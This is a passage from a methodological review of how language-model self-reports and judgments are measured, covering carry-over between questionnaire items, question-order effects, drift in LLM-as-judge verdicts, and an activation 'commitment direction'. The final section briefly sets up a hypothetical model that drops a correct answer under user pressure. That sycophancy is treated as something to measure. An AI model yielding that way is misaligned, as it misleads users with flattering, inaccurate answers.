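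They also checked whether the models' answers were consistent with each other. They collected 38 pairs of items that mean almost the same, such as taking charge and trying to lead others, and 73 pairs that contradict each other, such as distrusting people and trusting what they say. The models gave consistent answers to the similar pairs but often failed to give opposite answers to the contradictory ones. A model that repeats its last answer would show this pattern, but so would a model that agrees with most statements, even in fresh conversations, so the result can't be attributed to earlier answers alone. Still, it means that a model's answers can agree closely between runs and yet contradict each other.

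### Isolated and contextual scores measure different things

Sandhan and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the conversation history makes the scores more accurate as well as more consistent. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters, from works such as *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*, and compared the models' questionnaire scores with human ratings of the same characters.

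| | Alignment with human ratings (higher is better) | Average error (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers | 67.44 | 8.21 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fresh conversations | 67.92 | 6.94 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, retained history | 68.69 | 6.45 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, fresh conversations | 68.62 | 6.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, retained history | 68.93 | 6.42 |

The models did slightly better on both measures when they kept the conversation history. On the alignment measure, none of them did much better than random answers, which suggests that the measure isn't very sensitive. They differed more clearly from chance on the error measure, where keeping the history reduced the error by 0.49 and 0.25. An actor who can remember how they have played a character so far may well stay closer to the part. It is less clear that this applies to a model describing itself, because its answers can't be compared with human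 ratings of a known character.

Sandhan and colleagues' argument about real use is stronger. People who use a tutoring app may talk to the model for an hour, and if its manner changes over that hour, a test of isolated questions will miss the change. But the history in CAPE consists of up to 119 personality items and the model's answers to them, a conversation that almost no user has. They say that their findings still need testing in open-ended conversations.

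A researcher who wants to know how tutoring affects a model could run real tutoring sessions and ask each personality item as a forked question at the end. The tutoring could then influence every answer without the other items doing so. *PTCBENCH* (2026) does part of this by giving a personality test before and after a scenario such as losing a job. However, its prompts tell the model to take the scenario into account, so it partly measures how well the model follows that instruction. It also keeps a history of earlier exchanges, giving less weight to older ones.

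The two designs can be compared more exactly. Let sₖ be the score on item k of n, let I be the fixed instructions, and let E stand for the average over many runs. Fresh conversations estimate

F = (1/n) × Σ E[sₖ | I, qₖ],

while retained history estimates

R(π) = (1/n) × Σ E[sₖ | I, Hₖ(π), qₖ].

Here, π is the order of the questions, and Hₖ(π) is all the questions and answers before item k. F depends only on the model, the instructions and the items, while R also depends on the order and on the answers the model happens to give early on. More runs make both estimates more precise but don't remove the difference between them, because F describes how the model answers a single question about itself and R describes how it answers during a long interview.

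The agreement that Sandhan and colleagues found therefore can't show which design is better. Retained history could make R very repeatable but still leave it far from F. This may have happened with GPT-4-Turbo, whose answers changed a lot between the designs even though its runs with history mostly agreed with one another. As in the repetition model for two questions, agreement that comes from copying earlier answers isn't evidence of a stable trait.

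Carry-over can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists usually measure internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when the items for a trait go up and down together. Suppose a trait has 24 items, all worded in the same direction, and a model has no trait at all but carries enough over from one answer to the next that any two scores correlate at 0.1 across runs. Alpha is then

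(24 × 0.1) / (1 + 23 × 0.1) = 0.73.

This meaningless scale would pass the usual threshold for adequate reliability, which Salecha and colleagues give as an alpha of 0.7. Yet its average score would be less repeatable than with independent answers. The variance would be 1 + 23 × 0.1 = 3.3 times as large, because correlated errors don't cancel out. Salecha and colleagues found alphas above 0.8 for every trait, even though the scores depended heavily on the number of items in the prompt.

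Some instruments can't be split into isolated questions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses a set of risk questionnaires and tasks, six of which need a response history. In some of these, the answer to one question determines which question comes next. In a gambling task, the player's earlier choices are part of what they react to. For such instruments, the researcher has to keep the history, or write one and hold it constant.

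### Does the order of the questions matter?

Early evidence suggested that question order doesn't affect a model's answers. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 44-item Big Five questionnaire in its original order, in one fixed shuffled order and in 100 random orders. They used 100 combinations of instruction, language and answer format, and found no significant difference between the orders on any trait.

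This result is less certain than it appears. Extraversion fell from 4.11 in the original order to 3.94 in the random orders, and neuroticism rose from 2.27 to 2.44, with standard deviations of around 0.4. If each ordering covered all 100 combinations, as the description suggests, the standard error of each difference is about 0.06. Both differences would then be nearly three standard errors from zero, which doesn't fit the reported p-values of 0.05 and 0.36. Either the tests used fewer observations or the calculation contains an error. The differences are small regardless, at 0.17 points on a five-point scale.

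Sandhan and colleagues also found that order made little difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B were much more sensitive to it, especially when the items were grouped by trait. This makes sense if the models follow their earlier answers, because a tendency that starts by accident affects one trait most when items are grouped but spreads over all five when they are mixed.

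Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of question order, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They tested 25 open models (plus a few others in a separate experiment on reasoning) with 71 items about the Big Five and three darker traits, such as narcissism. The models answered one item at a time, with the earlier questions and answers kept in the conversation, in 250 random orders. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the answers should have differed only because of the order.

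For each question, Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the answers across the 250 orders. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. They call this substantial instability, with serious implications for safety. A model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. Not everyone would worry about such an occasional shift, but some of the smaller models varied far more.

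These results are compatible with the earlier null results. Huang and colleagues compared averages over whole traits and many prompts, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. For example, if each of nine items has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the answers vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.3 if all nine move together.

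Tosato and colleagues also compared retained history with fresh conversations. They used 100 paraphrases of each question and measured how much the answers varied, since shuffling the questions has no effect without a history. Retained history made the answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones.

The difference between small and large models fits what Sandhan and colleagues found in the Llama family. When they paraphrased the items, history lowered agreement slightly in the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it in the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. But the evidence for large models is limited. Tosato and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for their four large models. A signed-rank test on four models can't give a p-value below 0.125, so they must have counted individual questions as separate observations.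 That is reasonable for describing these four models, but it provides little evidence about large models in general.

Tosato and colleagues also found a parallel to the DeepSeek-R1 result when they tested reasoning separately, with shuffled questions and a temperature of 0.6. Answers generally varied more when the models reasoned first, both for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and for several open models. The researchers suggest that a model produces different justifications in different runs, which lead it to different answers. If the conversation history is kept, each answer can then influence the next.

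Researchers have started to take order effects into account. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gives each persona an 18-item questionnaire five times, in different random orders, and uses the median. This limits the effect of one unusual order, but it can't remove an influence present in every order, such as the model recognizing that the items come from a personality test. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* repeats its tests in several independent runs but uses the same item order each time, so any effect of that order will appear in every run and look like a stable property of the model.

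Newer models can give very consistent answers across separate conversations. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played patients and filled in a questionnaire about eating disorders. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the score was identical in all 50 separate runs. Five of the models then completed the questionnaire during a conversation with nine neutral exchanges, and four of the five gave higher scores as the conversation went on. Repeating the questionnaire in 50 new conversations would not have revealed this rise. However, the models were playing patients, not describing themselves.

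## Verdicts given after a run of earlier verdicts

Companies use language models as judges, for instance to review code or moderate comments, and they often put many items through one conversation. Carry-over can affect these verdicts just as it can affect answers to a questionnaire. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, measured the effect by asking models about the same item in a fresh conversation and after a run of earlier verdicts. (AMEL is short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments".)

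The answers are about code, comments and meals, not about the model, so they can't show how much a self-report would change. But unlike most of the personality studies, the experiment controls the share of "yes" and "no" in the history and includes models that were recent in early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. No user gives an opinion in these conversations, so a model can't be changing its answer to agree with someone.

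### The experiment

Temkit asked the model "Is this code production-ready?", "Is this comment appropriate?" and, about meals, "Is this a healthy choice?" Each question had 21 test items, of which seven were clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. The model saw the system prompt and one item, either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges about other items of the same kind. The verdicts in these exchanges were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Temkit put the exchanges together in advance and kept their verdicts accurate, so bad code got a "no" and good code a "yes".

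Twelve models answered, normally ten times for each combination of item and history, which gave 84,088 replies. For each combination, Temkit calculated a bias score,

B = P(r | history) − P(r | fresh conversation).

Here, r is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after a mostly-"no" or balanced one. If a model answers "no" in four of ten fresh conversations and in six of ten after a mostly-"no" history, B is +0.2. A positive B after a lopsided history means that the model gave the majority verdict more often than it did in fresh conversations.

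The average score was about −0.05, or −5 percentage points. Dividing this by the scores' standard deviation gives a standardised effect with a magnitude of 0.17. Temkit describes the effect as a pull towards the prevailing verdict, but under the formula a negative score means a pull away from it.

### Which way the answers moved

The problem is clearer when the three kinds of history are separated.

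| Earlier verdicts | Average score | Change in "yes" answers, according to the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% "no" | −0.11 | +11 points |
| Evenly split | −0.10 | +10 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.05 | +5 points |

According to the formula, all three histories made "yes" more common, and the mostly-"no" history had the largest effect, but the mostly-"no" and balanced histories pushed the models towards "no" according to Temkit's text.

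The raw results in the paper contradict a reading that would make the text right, in which the formula is misprinted and the scores give the change in "yes" answers throughout. Temkit lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano called inappropriate in all ten fresh conversations. After ten mostly-"no" exchanges, it called each of them appropriate all ten times, in replies that begin "Yes. This comment is appropriate". Their score is −1, as the formula requires, but it would be +1 if it gave the change in "yes" answers. Temkit acknowledges that these five answers moved away from the history, but treats them as extreme cases of resistance to it.

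In a separate test that supports the same conclusion, Temkit measured the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano would begin its verdict on code with "Yes". The probability averaged 0.13 in fresh conversations and rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories.

So the histories probably made the models answer "yes" more often overall. But both checks use the same small model, and the direction for the other eleven models depends on the formula being right. The project's public repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, lists a file with the individual replies, so a recount could settle the direction.

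A general move towards "yes" would also explain what Temkit describes as two regimes, in which models follow the history when it agrees with the right answer and resist it otherwise. Temkit counts "yes" as the right answer for the good and borderline items. If these items moved towards "yes" after any history, the models would seem to conform to a mostly-"yes" history and resist a mostly-"no" one. The clearly bad items hardly moved.

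The average of five points is hard to interpret because a move towards "yes" counts as positive after one kind of history and negative after the other two, so the scores partly cancel. Converting all three scores into changes in "yes" answers gives an average rise of a little over eight points.

### How large and how certain the effect is

Temkit couldn't classify 7.09% of the replies as "yes" or "no" and left them out. These replies often began with something like "This depends on", which may be the best answer to a borderline question. Most came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, and they were more common in fresh conversations (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%).

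To see how much the missing replies could matter, Temkit filled them all in, first in the way that would shrink the effect most and then in the way that would enlarge it most. The standardised effect was 0.03 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, with the same sign. Neither extreme is likely, because the missing replies would all have to distort the result in the same direction.

That range leaves out sampling error, which is larger than the reported p-value (less than 10⁻⁴⁶) suggests. Scores from the same model tend to be similar, so they aren't independent observations. In the paper's first version, which had 11 models, Temkit estimated that about 7,600 scores carried as much information as about 340 independent ones. An effect of 0.17 would then have a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.28, so it is probably real but could be quite small.

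The effect was larger when the model was uncertain. The standardised effect was 0.36 when its fresh replies to an item were split fairly evenly, compared with 0.15 when they were unanimous. Only 432 of 7,079 scores fell into the most uncertain group. Even for the items that Temkit wrote to be borderline, 79% of the scores came from models whose fresh replies were unanimous. This resembles the saturation that Kang found in Qwen's answers to survey questions. Researchers can't assume that a question people find difficult will also divide a model's answers.

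Temkit also found a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty and the size of its shift in either direction. Some of this correlation is noise. If a model says "yes" half the time, two batches of ten fresh conversations will differ by about 18 points on average by chance. The comparison of 0.36 with 0.15 is more convincing because it uses signed scores, in which random shifts tend to cancel.

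Longer histories had no detectably larger effect. In the first version, the fitted change between 5 and 50 turns was about 0.2 percentage points. Neither the mostly-"yes" nor the mostly-"no" histories showed a significant trend, though the balanced histories showed a slight one. When Temkit looked at first-word probabilities, GPT-4.1 Nano's seemed to level off by the fifth turn, but Llama 3.2 3B's did not show the same clean plateau.

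The shortest history in this experiment had five exchanges, so we don't know how one or two would affect a verdict. A researcher who asks for a rating and then a choice, for example, has only one exchange before the choice.

### Why a balanced history is no substitute

Balanced histories, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts, moved the answers by about ten points, nearly as much as the mostly-"no" ones. If earlier verdicts only pulled the next one towards the majority, the balanced histories should have had no effect. For the borderline items, Temkit's regression and formula together imply that "yes" became 21 points more common after a mostly-"no" history, 16 points after a balanced one and 4 points after a mostly-"yes" one. Balancing a history may avoid the extremes, but it doesn't restore the answers that would be given with no history.

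Temkit tested whether any long conversation would have this effect by replacing the balanced verdicts with 50 factual exchanges, such as naming the capital of France. On the code items, the shift fell from 45 points to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 30 to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano, where it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Most of the shift therefore depended on the earlier exchanges being judgments, even though they didn't favour either verdict. Perhaps the earlier verdicts affect how strict the model is. After seeing code with serious security holes rejected, it may accept code that is merely untidy.

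Answering a personality item or rating a preference is a judgment too. Alternating flattering and unflattering items might prevent a long run of similar answers, but it may not make each answer the same as it would be in a fresh conversation.

The balanced histories also cast doubt on Temkit's conclusion that any five mostly-"no" exchanges are enough to produce the shift, wherever they are. Temkit placed five such exchanges among 45 balanced ones, either at the start, at the end or spread throughout, and the shift was 36 to 39 points in every case. But 50 balanced exchanges shifted the same two models by an average of about 38 points on the same items, so the five mostly-"no" exchanges may have added nothing.

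In another experiment, three small models judged all 21 items of a kind in one conversation, so the history contained their own verdicts. When the items were sorted from good to bad, the average score differed from the fresh baseline by 1.5 points, which was not significant. When good and bad items alternated, it differed by 11.6 points. Alternating the items therefore moved the average further from the baseline, although the sorted order may have shifted scores in opposite directions that cancelled out.

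Temkit still recommends mixing the items if they have to go in one conversation, because the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100% over the sorted conversation and showed no such trend in the mixed one. But all the bad items came at the end of the sorted conversation, so the share would have risen even without carry-over, as Temkit acknowledges in the appendix.

Lowering the temperature doesn't seem to help either. With GPT-4.1 Nano on code, the shift was 28 points at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 and 11 points at 1.0, though the difference was not significant.

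For consequential decisions, Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for every item, despite the higher cost. This removes the influence of earlier verdicts but doesn't guarantee a better verdict. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, rejected the comment "This company is terrible and their CEO should be ashamed" in every fresh conversation, though many moderators would allow it.

### Earlier cases and earlier verdicts can have opposite effects

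*AMEL* is a single-author preprint, and its histories vary the items and the verdicts together, so a mostly-"no" history contains both more bad items and more "no" verdicts. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, varied the two separately. They tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 65 refund and claim requests that were close calls for the model. In one, a customer wanted a refund for a game after playing it for three hours, but the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play. The prompt also contained three similar past cases, and the researchers changed either the facts of these cases or the recorded decisions.

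Changing the recorded decisions in the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by 42 points (95% interval 31 to 52). When no decisions were recorded, the facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Approval was 26 points lower (13 to 40) when those facts supported approval than when they supported denial. This may be because three hours of play looks worse next to three customers who had each played for less than two. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 33 and 21 points.

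The facts had an effect of about 25 points on requests that human annotators would approve and 23 points on those they would deny, so the effect wasn't simply a correction.

The past cases in these comparisons were near-copies of the new request. When Yao and colleagues used past cases that resembled a different request under the same policy, the recorded decisions changed approval by only 9 points (0 to 16.5), while the facts still changed it by 22 points in the other direction. The histories in *AMEL* also consist of other items, so a contrast with those items could outweigh any tendency to repeat the earlier verdicts. This would fit the smaller rise in "yes" answers after mostly-"yes" histories, but it doesn't explain why "yes" also became more common after these histories than in fresh conversations.

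The closest independent test of carry-over is a smaller experiment by Yao and colleagues. DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases itself, then got a borderline request in the same conversation. Approval of that request was 9 points lower after three approvals than after three denials, but the interval runs from 27 points lower to 5 points higher, so the experiment doesn't settle the direction of the effect.

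Other researchers have studied scores instead of yes/no verdicts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), the judge sees an earlier score for the answer it is grading, chosen at random so that it contains no information about quality. Yao and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such scores influence new ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines essays that a model grades on several dimensions. Grading each dimension in a separate call halved the tendency of one overall impression to affect all the scores, though this result is exploratory. The remaining effect can't come from earlier scores in the same conversation, but every call still uses the same essay and the same model.

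Opposing effects could also hide carry-over in self-reports. A model that has just rated debugging at 9 might rate the next task higher because it repeats its earlier rating, or lower because the task seems dull by comparison. If the two effects are about equally strong, the average rating won't change, and a researcher who only compares averages will miss both. Armstrong's method can separate them if the researcher keeps the earlier task the same and writes different ratings into the history. The researcher can then measure the effect of the earlier task by changing it and leaving the rating out.

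## How one earlier answer changes the next inside a model

Researchers can write an answer into a model's history to see whether it changes the next answer. To see how it causes the change, they have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Armstrong did this for 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and range from 0.5 billion to about 72 billion parameters.

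### Two conversations that differ in one token

The experiment uses six yes/no questions for each kind of entity. For an activity such as chess, the questions are whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous. Any of the six can come first and any of the other five second, which gives 30 ordered pairs per entity.

One of these pairs is "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The system prompt tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong sets the first answer to Yes in one conversation and No in the other, and keeps everything else the same. In each, Armstrong reads off the probabilities the model gives to Yes and No for the second question.

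The comparison uses log-odds. If a model answers Yes with probability p and No otherwise, the log-odds of Yes are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero when p is 0.5, positive when Yes is more likely and negative when No is. The coupling of a pair is

κ = (log-odds of Yes after a first Yes) − (log-odds of Yes after a first No).

As an invented example, suppose the probability that the model answers Yes when asked whether chess is mainly a hobby is 0.60 after a first Yes and 0.45 after a first No. The log-odds are 0.41 and −0.20, and the coupling is the difference between them, 0.61. A positive coupling means that a second Yes is more likely after a first Yes than after a first No, and a negative coupling means that it is less likely.

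The coupling compares two histories with each other, but not with a fresh conversation. The first question can shift the second answer whatever the reply was. In the example, the model might answer Yes 52% of the time if nobody had asked about sport, or it might answer Yes 80% of the time. A coupling of zero means that the second answer doesn't depend on which first answer is in the conversation, but it doesn't rule out carry-over.

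A given coupling can also change the model's answers a lot or hardly at all. Probabilities of 0.9990 and 0.9982 produce a coupling of about 0.6 too, but the model would answer Yes nearly every time in both cases. Near-certain answers are common. In the 19 instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions and act as assistants), about two thirds of the second answers had a probability of at least 99% when the question was asked on its own.

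In 21 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability that the second was Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. Because so many answers are nearly certain, these averages probably combine many pairs in which the probability barely changes with a few in which the second answer flips.

The exception is Qwen3-0.6B, whose second answer always moved towards the first, by an average of 71 points. The repetition model from the Gallup example would produce this with r = 0.71, because when respondents copy their first answer at rate r, switching that answer changes the probability of the second by r. But most of the other models had many negative couplings, which copying can't produce.

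### The commitment direction

These models process text in layers, and at each layer they hold a long list of numbers for every token. Armstrong records the list at the answer token, once when the answer is Yes and once when it is No, and subtracts one from the other:

d(q) = h(Yes; q) − h(No; q).

Here, q is the question and h is the list of numbers at a chosen layer. The difference is like an arrow in a space with many dimensions, pointing from the state after a No to the state after a Yes. Armstrong calls it the commitment direction, although the definition doesn't imply that the model feels bound by its answer.

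This calculation doesn't use the second question, because the conversation ends at the first answer. So the directions for "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" come from separate conversations. Armstrong then measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

Coupling tended to be higher when the two directions were more similar. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models and was generally higher in larger ones. These figures come from entities not used to choose the layer, although the question templates were the same.

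Two questions could have similar directions just because they are worded similarly. Controlling for how similar the questions' text was, and how similar the model's states were just before it answered, lowered the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.68. Armstrong also replaced the weights of 12 models with random numbers. The correlation was then close to zero in ten and weaker than in any trained model in the other two.

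The prediction works least well for second answers with lower standalone probabilities, where it would be most useful because those answers are easier to change. Averaged over the instruction-tuned models, the correlation was 0.53 for second answers with a standalone probability below 90%, compared with 0.75 for those at 99% or higher. The similarity of two directions also can't predict a difference between the two question orders, because it is the same whichever question comes first.

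### Removing the direction

A correlation doesn't show that the model uses the direction, so Armstrong removed it and measured how much of the coupling remained. The first step was to average the directions of many questions into one shared direction for each layer. The edit then replaces each list of numbers h with

h − ((h · u) − m) × u,

where u is the shared direction, scaled to length 1, and h · u is how far the state lies along it. The number m is the average of this value in ordinary text from Wikipedia. After the edit, every state has the same value m along the direction, so the direction can no longer carry a difference between Yes and No. Everything at right angles to it stays as it was.

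This edit left at most 15% of the coupling in any model. When the pairs were sorted by how certain the model was of its second answer, at most 17% remained. Removing a random direction from the same layers left between 75% and 106%, so general damage from editing the activations doesn't explain the result.

The direction also works across topics. In a separate test, a shared direction calculated only from the other three kinds of entity accounted for most of what a single edit could transfer in nearly every model. The models carry forward largely the same thing from an answer about chess as from one about tomatoes or lawyers.

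Each percentage is the slope of a line through the origin relating the coupling after the edit to the coupling before it, so pairs with a large coupling count most. If the edit introduced new shifts unrelated to the old ones, they would mostly cancel out and leave the slope near zero. A result of 6% therefore means little of the original pattern remains, but individual pairs could still have some coupling.

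To get these results, Armstrong had to edit every token across a band of layers, including the tokens of the second question. Editing only the first answer's token, at one middle or late layer, left 16% to 88% of the coupling. By that layer, later tokens had already picked up some of the information. Because the wider edit also affects the second question, it could work partly by weakening a general tendency to say yes or no, whether or not the first answer caused that tendency. The edit's side effects suggest that this happens in some models.

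### Why the influence can reverse

A model that has already answered a question may have a reason to give the same answer again. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models were reluctant to change an answer when they could still see it, even after receiving advice against it. But if a model has called chess a sport and is then asked whether chess is mainly a hobby, a wish to be consistent wouldn't favor either answer, because both are compatible with calling it a sport.

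In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, the coupling was negative for more than half of the pairs. Some negative couplings make sense, since having called a tomato a vegetable is a reason not to call it a fruit. But the meaning of the questions alone can't explain the results, because all the models got the same questions and the share of pairs with a positive coupling ranged from 12% to 100%.

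To find out what differs, Armstrong added a fixed-size step towards Yes along the shared direction and recorded how the second answer changed. In nearly all the models tested, the size and sign of that change predicted the coupling, but how strongly the first question shifted the model along the direction did not. The coupling's sign therefore depends mainly on how the model responds to the direction when it reaches the second question.

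Instruction tuning changes this response. The table compares three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The last column gives the share of questions for which a step towards Yes made a Yes less likely.

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions with a reversed response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
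| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 96% |

The last three rows all start from the same base model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later release, and its different further training raised the share of reversed responses from 14% to 96%. Reversed responses became more common after instruction tuning in all three base models, but three are too few to show what instruction tuning does in general.

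Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found something similar when they put a sentence with an irrelevant number before factual questions. They asked Qwen and Llama models to pick one of nine numerical answers and traced which internal pathways made the option matching the irrelevant number more competitive with the correct one. Instruction tuning left these pathways in roughly the same layers but changed which of them mattered most.

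Both studies also found the influence in earlier layers of the Llama models than of the Qwen models. Owusu and colleagues located it in the middle to late layers of the Qwen models. In Armstrong's experiment, later tokens started to pick up the first answer 35–65% of the way through the Qwen models, but only 15–30% of the way through the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models.

The direction of the influence differed, however. The irrelevant number moved the average answer towards itself in all four models that Owusu and colleagues tested. Two of these were the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for which Armstrong found a positive coupling in only 44% and 19% of pairs, respectively. Neither model should therefore be described as generally following or generally resisting earlier text.

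### A change of prompt can reverse the effect

The sign can change even if the weights stay the same. Armstrong tested six models with two other prompts. One kept the survey role but turned the questions into statements to mark as true or false, and the other told the model that it was a helpful assistant. These are the shares of pairs with a positive coupling:

| Instruction-tuned model | Survey, yes/no | Survey, true/false | Helpful assistant, yes/no |
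| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 18% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 46% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 33% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 47% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 35% | 59% |

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first Yes usually made a second Yes less likely when the model was prompted as a survey respondent, and more likely when it was prompted as an assistant. Changing the answer words to True and False made little difference, so the reversal seems to come from the role. The similarity of the two directions still predicted the coupling under the assistant prompt, with a correlation of 0.60.

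The model used the direction differently under the two prompts. Armstrong identified the ten attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, that contributed most to the coupling under the survey prompt. Under the assistant prompt, the same ten heads worked against the overall effect, with a contribution of −70%. In the other five models, the survey heads still accounted for between 52% and 88% of the coupling under the assistant prompt.

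Kang used the same Qwen model in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* and also found that giving the model a role can greatly change an order effect. For one pair of survey questions, the shifts in the two "yes" rates added up to about 1 percentage point under a direct instruction, but 100 points when the model had to answer as an average American adult in 1979.

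A correction for carry-over that works for one model or prompt may therefore fail for another. Suppose a researcher finds that an earlier Yes tends to lower the next answer in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 under the survey prompt, and so adjusts later answers upwards. Under the assistant prompt, the same adjustment would make most of the errors larger. The researcher would have to measure the effect again for every model, new release and system prompt. They would also have to measure it for each pair of questions, because in nearly every model an earlier Yes raises some later answers and lowers others.

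### Removing the direction or starting a new conversation

If one direction carries most of the coupling, a researcher could keep all the questions in one conversation and remove the direction throughout. Armstrong measured how this affects the rest of the model's behaviour. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity rose to 15 times its original value, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 23 percentage points.

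Most of the damage came from editing the first token of the text. Many models direct a large share of their attention to this token whatever it is, and its activations can be very large. When the edit skipped the first token, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B, while the coupling stayed just as low.

The edit can change answers to questions asked on their own, where there is no earlier answer to remove, and this is a more serious problem for a study of self-reports. When the edit skipped the first token, 16 of the 19 models gave the same answer to at least 90% of these questions. The other three were Qwen2.5-0.5B at 78%, Qwen3-4B at 66% and Qwen3-1.7B at 60%. In the two Qwen3 models, the average change in log-odds was about as large as the model's typical confidence in an answer. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency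 to answer yes or no.

Asking the second question in a fresh conversation measures the standalone answer directly, without an edit that could distort it. It also doesn't require access to activations, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give outside researchers for their main models. The edit leaves the earlier question in the conversation and only makes the second answer similar whether the first was Yes or No. That shared answer can still differ from the one the model would give if it had never seen the first question.

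The edit could be more useful when a researcher has to keep the earlier conversation, for example when studying how a model's answers change over an hour of tutoring. But it might also remove consistency that the researcher wants to preserve, since people often expect an assistant's answers to agree with what it said earlier. Armstrong did not test tasks that depend on this consistency, and recommends against using the edit in practice without checking how it affects the task.

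### From forced answers about chess to self-reports

The models in this experiment did not choose their first answers. If a model assigns 99% probability to chess being a game, one of the two conversations contains an answer the model would almost never give. Sandhan and colleagues' false personality histories have the same weakness on a larger scale.

Models can react differently to inserted text than to text they wrote themselves. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that instruction-tuned models were more certain about the next token when continuing their own responses than when continuing another model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Part of the effect came from an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was, and models became less certain after an unexpected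 token.

This could produce a coupling by itself, even if the meaning of the first answer had no effect. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering Yes to the second question are 7 after a first answer it was likely to give and 6 after one it was unlikely to give. The coupling is then +1 if the unlikely first answer is No and −1 if it is Yes.

However, surprise probably isn't the main explanation. The shared direction always points from No to Yes, while a signal of surprise would depend on which answer the model expected. If surprise were the main explanation, removing the shared direction should leave much of the coupling in place, unless the unexpected answer was nearly always the same one. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied whole responses, so the effect of a single inserted word may be smaller. Researchers could test this directly by sampling the model's own first answers and comparing the conversations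 in which it said Yes with those in which it said No, though this would only work for questions on which the model is uncertain.

Many self-reports also use ratings, unlike these yes-or-no questions, and a rating of 7 may affect the next answer differently from a Yes. The Qwen3 models had their reasoning mode switched off, so they could not reason in writing about their earlier answer before giving the next one. None of the questions was about the model itself. A model asked whether it likes debugging and then whether it would choose debugging might respond to its first answer much as it does with chess, or it might treat that answer as a fact about its own character and follow it more closely. The effect of the assistant prompt on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 shows that results from a model playing a survey respondent can't settle this.

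## Asking for a prediction in one conversation and observing behaviour in another

Unlike a forced answer about chess, a model's prediction of its own behaviour can be right or wrong about the model, because researchers can go on to observe the behaviour.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can predict how easily it gives in to pressure. In each of 100 new conversations, the model answers a history question correctly, and the user then insists that a different answer is right. The model abandons its correct answer in 30 of them.

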